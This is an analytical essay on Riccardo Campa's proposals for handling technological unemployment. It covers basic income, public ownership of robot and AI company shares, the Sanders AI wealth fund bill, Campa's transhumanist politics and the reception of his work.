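Campa assumes that governments will still be able to raise money. In the same journal issue, Gajewska argued in *Technological Unemployment but Still a Lot of Work* that both technological unemployment and a basic income would leave states less able to provide services. Hughes explains in his summary of her article that lost jobs shrink the incomes governments tax, while a basic income adds to government spending and makes labour more expensive. Gajewska expected people to meet more of their needs by organising among themselves, outside the market and the state.

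High unemployment could seriously reduce tax revenue. Income tax and national insurance provide 42% of the British government's tax revenue, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. The American equivalents provide about 84% of federal revenue, although some of that comes from income tax on dividends and other investment income. Transformer estimates that revenue from employment could fall by around a fifth if unemployment reached 20%, as Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted. That would cost Britain about 8% of its tax revenue and the United States about 17% of federal revenue.

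But the money that firms save on wages can become profit, which the state can tax. Suppose a machine replaces a worker who cost €30,000 a year, of which the state collected 40%, or €12,000. If the whole saving becomes profit and the state taxes it at 24%, Italy's main corporate rate, it collects €7,200. It has lost €4,800 and now has an unemployed person to support. Gajewska's objection is therefore strong against present tax systems but weaker against Campa, who wants to tax the robots' profits much more heavily. Taxing profits is difficult, though, because they move abroad more easily than workers do. A public shareholding has the advantage that its income rises automatically when wages turn into profits.

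Hughes (2014), who like Campa wants a basic income, argued in *A Strategic Opening for a Basic Income Guarantee* that left and right might agree on the idea, since the left wants security for everyone and the right wants less welfare bureaucracy. But pooling the main American benefits, including public pensions and food stamps, would provide only about $5,000 per adult. A decent income would need steep taxes and more public ownership, and he expected conservatives to fight both. In a poll he cited, 35% of Americans supported a basic income and 31% supported a public fund that would buy company shares.

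Opinion now looks more favourable, at least where AI companies are concerned. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reported that 69% supported forcing AI companies to hand half their stock to a public fund. The two polls asked different questions, so they don't measure a trend. Still, the newer proposal is harsher, since companies would have to give up the shares rather than sell them. People may like it because a few very rich companies would pay. The result doesn't show Hughes was wrong, because he was predicting what would happen when voters saw the full cost of a decent basic income, which half of the AI industry would not cover.

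### Public funds for AI shares

The American senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that comes close to Albus's plan. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, paid in stock to a sovereign wealth fund. His office estimated, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that a 5% annual dividend would pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America. A seven-member commission would use the fund's voting shares to block harmful decisions. According to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, the tax would cover companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics. Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI businesses from the rest.

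The payment would be about $1,000 a year, which is too little to live on. Paying $1,000 a month at the same 5% would take a fund of about $84 trillion. Even the smaller dividend depends on the companies paying out cash. If they don't, the fund has to sell shares, and its stake shrinks. Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would still lose value, and people who relied on the dividend would bear some of the loss.

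Sanders justifies the tax much as Campa does. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that humanity should benefit from AI's wealth because AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity". Campa calls his version "epistemic communalism", meaning that science and technology are collective products whose benefits people should share. He adds that it would be unfair to tax workers to fund research that ends up pushing them aside. This is a good argument for sharing the gains, but it doesn't favour share ownership over taxes. It is also hard to reconcile with a national dividend. If the knowledge belongs to humanity, Americans have no special claim to it, and neither would the citizens of a semi-autarkic Italy.

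The main objections to the bill concern the state's conflicting roles. Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a government can't neutrally regulate companies it partly owns. DeHaven also rejects the comparison with the Norwegian and Alaskan funds, because their money came from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have an incentive to keep the companies from ever failing. Campa counts the power to rescue firms as an advantage of public ownership, but a government whose voters live on dividends might rescue badly run firms as readily as good ones.

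Among AI companies, OpenAI has suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" with a stake in AI, and Anthropic has called for national sovereign wealth funds. Their motives may be mixed. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that both may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. If he is right, the public would take on some of the companies' risk as well as a share of their gains.

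A further problem for Italy is that most of the companies are foreign. In *La stretta AI sul lavoro e la necessaria distribuzione del valore*, an Italian newspaper article from June 2026, Costa recalls the economist Wassily Leontief's remark that tractors made farm horses irrelevant, while farm workers kept an income by coming to own the tractors. In fact, most farm workers left farming. Costa thinks ownership could also work as a remedy for robots, which are physical objects that many people can own, but would be much harder to apply to AI models and data, which cost almost nothing to copy and tend to create monopolies.

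Companies own AI models, and governments can divide company shares among citizens, as Sanders proposes. Costa therefore goes too far when he writes that nobody can distribute a share of an AI model as one could a share of a tractor. But Italy, which can tax or nationalise a robot in a Turin factory, can't order a Californian company to hand over half its stock. It would have to buy the shares at the market price, and interest on the debt would use up much of the income. For software, a country like Italy can probably collect more by taxing local sales than by owning the producers, though Campa prefers ownership.

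The state could still own some of the physical equipment that AI runs on. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British member of parliament Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build the machines and share the wealth. A fund that pays for new data centres at home gets its stake without seizing anything, but the public must invest before it knows whether there will be profits to share.

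## How do the proposals fit his transhumanist politics, and how have they been received?

Campa's interest in public ownership puts him on the left of the transhumanist movement. In *Transumanesimo e religioni*, Campa (2026) describes transhumanism as a cultural movement that promotes science and technology as ways to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and restricted mental abilities. Its supporters see no reason to think human evolution has finished. The biologist Julian Huxley gave the word its modern meaning in 1957. In 1998, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce set up the World Transhumanist Association to bring national groups together.

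A transhumanist need not support a basic income. The association's founders wrote that transhumanists disagree about politics, and Moravec, whose forecasts Campa relies on, had a reputation as a defender of capitalism. Campa sides with the technoprogressives, who want democratic control of these technologies and a wide distribution of their benefits.

Campa founded the Italian Transhumanist Association in 2004 and is now its honorary president, according to his AbeBooks biography. He was a director of the World Transhumanist Association from 2006 to 2008. He is a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a technoprogressive think tank whose journal published both of his 2014 articles.

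In *On Transhumanism and European Left*, the Finnish journalist Juha Matias Lehtonen asked Campa which three breakthroughs would do most to improve society. He chose slower ageing, robots that would replace all involuntary work, and artificial meat that would end the killing of animals. People who lost their jobs to the robots would receive a "citizen salary". As with robots, Campa wants to keep biotechnology and widen access to it. He argues that a ban would create a black market open only to gangsters and the very rich, and that if only the rich could enhance themselves, class struggle might become a "species struggle".

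Campa overstated his case when he told Lehtonen that people work as long as they did a century ago. The figures he quotes elsewhere from Gallino show annual working hours falling by almost half.

Transhumanism has little effect on the economics of Campa's proposals. His 2014 articles don't rely on enhancing workers so that they can keep up with the machines. His transhumanism shows most clearly in a footnote to his ideal of a society in which unconscious machines work for sentient beings. The footnote extends "sentient beings" to posthumans, cyborgs and some animals. Campa also writes that machines might one day become conscious. If they did, his ideal would give them a claim to stop working too, and he does not say who would then do the work.

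### More machines and a changed system

Campa owes most to James Hughes, the American sociologist who introduced the 2014 special issue. In "Embrace the End of Work" (2004), Hughes argued that neither the right's tax cuts and deregulation nor the left's retraining and public investment could reverse unemployment caused by automation and globalisation. He wanted governments to expand automation and public income payments together until nobody had to work. Campa adopted his argument that expensive labour encourages firms to automate, and ends *Workers and Automata* with Hughes's choice between "Luddism, barbarism or a universal basic income guarantee".

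Hughes and Campa differ on trade. Hughes warned libertarians that without a universal income they might face a populist backlash against free trade. Campa recommends a partial and temporary retreat from free trade as part of the solution.

Campa calls his position a "third way" between the Luddites, who want to get rid of the machines, and their opponents, who deny that the machines cause unemployment. He thinks both sides pay too much attention to technology and too little to the economic system in which firms use it. He sums up Marx's view as "technology is good, the system is bad", and wants both more robots and a change in how society distributes wealth.

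He also suspects that class interest decides which problems count as ethical. Campa argues that the ruling classes treated unemployment as a technical problem as long as robots replaced only factory workers. He expected them to treat it as an ethical problem once a machine could do the work of a manager, doctor or teacher. Public alarm did grow after chatbots began to do office work, which fits his prediction, although the speed of the change and fears about safety could also explain it.

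The third way is less unusual than Campa suggests. An economist can reject the Luddite fallacy and still want the winners from new technology to compensate the losers. Krugman, whom Campa cites, called for a guaranteed minimum income without proposing to ban machines or replace capitalism. Campa differs in how much more he would change, including the ownership of industry and banks.

### Why he rejects a ban on AI

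Campa accepts that machines can ruin people's lives, but he doesn't think governments should ban them. He argues that if one country banned AI but kept trading with the rest of the world, its goods could not match the price and quality of goods that robots make elsewhere. Its firms would lose customers and close, and unemployment would probably rise.

The country could protect those firms by closing its borders to imports, which Campa grants might save jobs for a while. But people would still want foreign technology, and smugglers would supply it. The government would need police or soldiers to stop them, and the smugglers, or foreign governments serving large companies, might then stir up rebellions. The country would also lack the technology to defend itself in a war. These objections apply less to the semi-autarky that Campa recommends, which would let the country keep its advanced technology.

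A worldwide ban would remove the foreign threat, but a few dissenting states could defeat the ban. Only a dominant world power could force them to comply, and Campa argues that no country could remain dominant after giving up the most powerful technology. Even a successful world regime would have to suppress the underlying science by destroying libraries and imprisoning or killing scientists, and bright children might still rediscover it.

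This case is convincing against abolishing computers but weaker against narrower restrictions, which don't require anyone to burn books. Smuggling a program is easy, but hiding the large data centres that companies use to train the most advanced AI is much harder. Agreements can also survive a few dissenters. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it, yet most countries still have no nuclear weapons. AI is harder to restrain in one respect, because a country that gives it up also gives up cheaper goods.

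Campa wrote in 2014 that no political agenda contemplated a ban on AI. In October 2025, however, prominent scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and by 2026 limits on the most powerful systems had become a mainstream political issue. Governments can also slow a technology without banning it. For example, Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, has called for a moratorium on new data centres.

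Campa points out that replacement jobs may appear a year or two after the old ones disappear, and that people cannot go without food in the meantime. This gives him a reason to take slower automation seriously, since it would reduce the number of people waiting for those jobs. A country that slowed automation on its own would still lose some business to its competitors, but probably much less than one that banned AI.

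### Who has a claim to the gains?

Epistemic communalism, Campa's moral case for sharing the gains, goes back to a 2006 article on transhumanism in *Mondoperaio*, an Italian socialist journal. He developed it in his book *Etica della scienza pura* (2007). The name echoes the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued that scientific discoveries belong to the community, not to the people who make them.

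Campa bases his argument partly on shared knowledge and partly on the taxes that pay for research, and each supports a different payment. To illustrate shared knowledge, he gives the example of a quantum computer made by a Japanese company, which he says nobody could have conceived without Democritus, Galileo, Leibniz and other thinkers.

Shared knowledge gives Italians no special claim to the profits from Italian robots. Italy has about 0.7% of the world's population, so Italians would receive about 0.7% of those profits if they were divided equally worldwide. They would receive the same share of American and Chinese profits, which might suit Italy because it imports most of its AI.

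The appeal to shared knowledge also gives little guidance on how much each person should get. Makers of bicycles and bread rely on inherited knowledge too, so the argument applies to nearly all income, not just income from robots. In another article in the 2014 issue, Jamie Bronstein discusses Thomas Paine's proposal to pay citizens for their share of natural resources. Paine's case is simpler because nobody made the land. Campa gives no rule for dividing the value of the quantum computer between its inventors and everyone whose ideas they used.

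The argument from public money fits a national payment better, since a country's taxpayers can reasonably expect a return on what they fund. But it gives Italians a fairly small claim, because by Campa's own account Italy invests very little in research and has no manufacturers of computers or mobile phones. The argument also favours people who have paid tax in Italy, whether or not they are citizens.

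The best defence of national payments is that national governments can tax firms and pay people, and no world government exists to do so. But a poor country with no robot industry would have little to distribute, so if everyone has a claim to the gains, rich countries should send some of the money abroad.

### Italy's plans for migrant workers

The question of who gets paid is more pressing because of Campa's views on immigration. In February 2011, the Italian labour ministry estimated that the country would need about 100,000 immigrant workers a year until 2015 and 260,000 a year from 2016 to 2020, or 1.8 million in all. It expected the labour force to shrink by 5.5% to 7.9% over the decade while employment grew.

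Campa argued that the ministry had made a huge error by basing its forecast on rising production without allowing for automation, which would let firms produce more with fewer people. He said it had also ignored the economic crisis and the firms that were closing or moving abroad. He found it "schizophrenic" to bring in workers on the grounds that Italy had too many jobs while raising the retirement age, which left fewer openings for the young.

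Campa asked what would happen to six million immigrants if robots replaced nurses and bricklayers. They would have no work, no vote and no right to many benefits. He also doubted that Italy had seriously tried to integrate them, and asked whether anyone had checked their skills or the balance of men and women. The six million figure is misleading as a count of workers because Campa added the ministry's 1.8 million workers to about four million foreigners already living in Italy, some of whom were children.

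Employment in 2020 fell short of the ministry's forecast, but that was the first year of the pandemic. By 2024, about 24 million people in Italy had jobs, within the range the ministry had expected four years earlier. Robots have not replaced nurses or bricklayers. Giorgia Meloni's government, though sceptical of immigration, authorised about 450,000 work entries from outside the European Union for 2023 to 2025 and nearly 500,000 for the following three years. Campa was right that a labour forecast should take automation into account, but he greatly overestimated how quickly it would make these workers unnecessary.

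His worry about immigrants' rights also counts against his own proposals. In the version of the share plan he describes, each citizen receives shares at birth. A nurse who moved to Italy at thirty would get none, even if she paid Italian taxes for the rest of her career. Someone who believes in epistemic communalism should find that hard to accept. A payment to all residents, perhaps after a few years in the country, would fit the principle better, but it would cost more and might make voters less willing to admit immigrants.

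### Hughes and the Five Star Movement

Hughes gave the first notable response to the 2014 articles in his introduction to the special issue. He agreed with Campa that slowing innovation was futile and that governments would need to provide a basic income. He also wrote that Campa explored the "more statist implications" of technological unemployment, meaning expanded state ownership and trade controls. Hughes had just remarked that the experience of communism made an earlier writer's statism far less attractive, so the label may suggest some unease, but he did not argue against Campa's plan.

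Hughes also made Campa sound more certain than he was. In his summary, Hughes says Campa regards state ownership, trade controls and a basic income as "inevitable and desirable" responses. Campa does find them desirable, but he concludes that the most likely future lies somewhere between his best and worst cases and will vary by country.

The Italian politician Claudio Cominardi wrote the preface to Campa's *La società degli automi*. Cominardi represented the Five Star Movement in the Chamber of Deputies from 2013 to 2022, sat on its labour committee, and had already proposed a parliamentary resolution on technology and employment. R.E TE. Imprese Italia, an alliance of small-business associations, warned in its evidence to the committee, *Discussione congiunta delle risoluzioni 7-00449 Cominardi e 7-00808 Tinagli* (2016), that nobody could work out in the abstract how innovation affects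 the whole economy.

Cominardi and his colleague Tiziana Ciprini later presented "Lavoro 2025", a study of how work might change over ten years, at a two-day conference in parliament. They defended a citizen's income there, according to Bollettino ADAPT's *M5S/ Lavoro*. The sociologist Domenico De Masi led the study, so Campa was not the only academic whose work on automation interested the party.

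Cominardi was an undersecretary at the labour ministry from June 2018 to September 2019, while the government introduced its *reddito di cittadinanza* (citizen's income). His post was the closest Campa's circle came to power, but it is not evidence that Campa shaped the law. Five Star had been campaigning for a citizen's income since 2013, four years before Campa's book appeared, and the benefit was conditional, whereas Campa wanted an unconditional one.

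### Criticism by name

Little published criticism addresses Campa's economic proposals by name. Marchant, Stevens and Hennessy objected to basic income in general, and Gajewska's doubts about funding concerned governments in general. Much of the attention to his work comes from organisations he belongs to. IEET's one-sentence notice, *A new book by Riccardo Campa on robots and technological unemployment* (2018), for example, called his essays "very timely".

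The nearest thing to an outside critique is Ruben Lehtonen's undergraduate thesis, *Technological Unemployment and Policy* (2018), which uses Campa's history of the idea to define the debate about whether technology causes serious unemployment. Lehtonen argues that this debate has the wrong focus, because people want jobs mainly for the income. This is a fair criticism of the debate, but it hardly applies to Campa's remedies, which are designed to give people an income without a job.

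Lehtonen's doubts about basic income are more relevant, although he doesn't direct them at Campa. Like Gajewska, he thinks governments would struggle to fund a basic income once wages disappeared. He would therefore give each citizen a portfolio of shares, most of it widely diversified and the rest weighted towards companies where the person shops. His proposal is very close to the share-owning version of the planned end of work, though he doesn't cite Campa's 2014 articles.

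To win over existing shareholders, Lehtonen would cut corporate tax and issue just enough new shares to keep share prices the same. Suppose firms make a profit of $\Pi$, pay tax at rate $t$ and distribute the rest. If the government abolishes the tax and citizens receive a fraction $s$ of the shares, the existing owners are no worse off when

$$(1-s)\,\Pi = (1-t)\,\Pi, \qquad \text{so } s = t.$$

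Citizens then receive $t\,\Pi$, the same amount the government used to collect. A smaller tax cut works the same way. The plan avoids a fight with shareholders because it takes nothing from them, but it also raises no new money. Italy's corporate tax brings in roughly €50 billion a year, or about €1,000 per adult. Lehtonen expects welfare savings to make up for the lost revenue, but people could not live on €1,000 a year, so most welfare spending would have to continue. Campa's plan would pay more only if the state took a larger share of profits, which shareholders would resist.

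Campa's better-known opponents object to transhumanism rather than to his economics. In his 2026 article on the religious beliefs of early transhumanists, he discusses two Catholic documents from the same year, including an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, and complains that they confuse the movement's official aim of much longer lives with a desire for immortality. He acknowledges that being an insider may bias his account, but thinks outsiders have biases too.

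Campa's main arguments about jobs date from before ChatGPT, and he appears to have published little on employment since, though he published a revised edition of *Mutare o perire*, his book on the challenge of transhumanism, in 2025.
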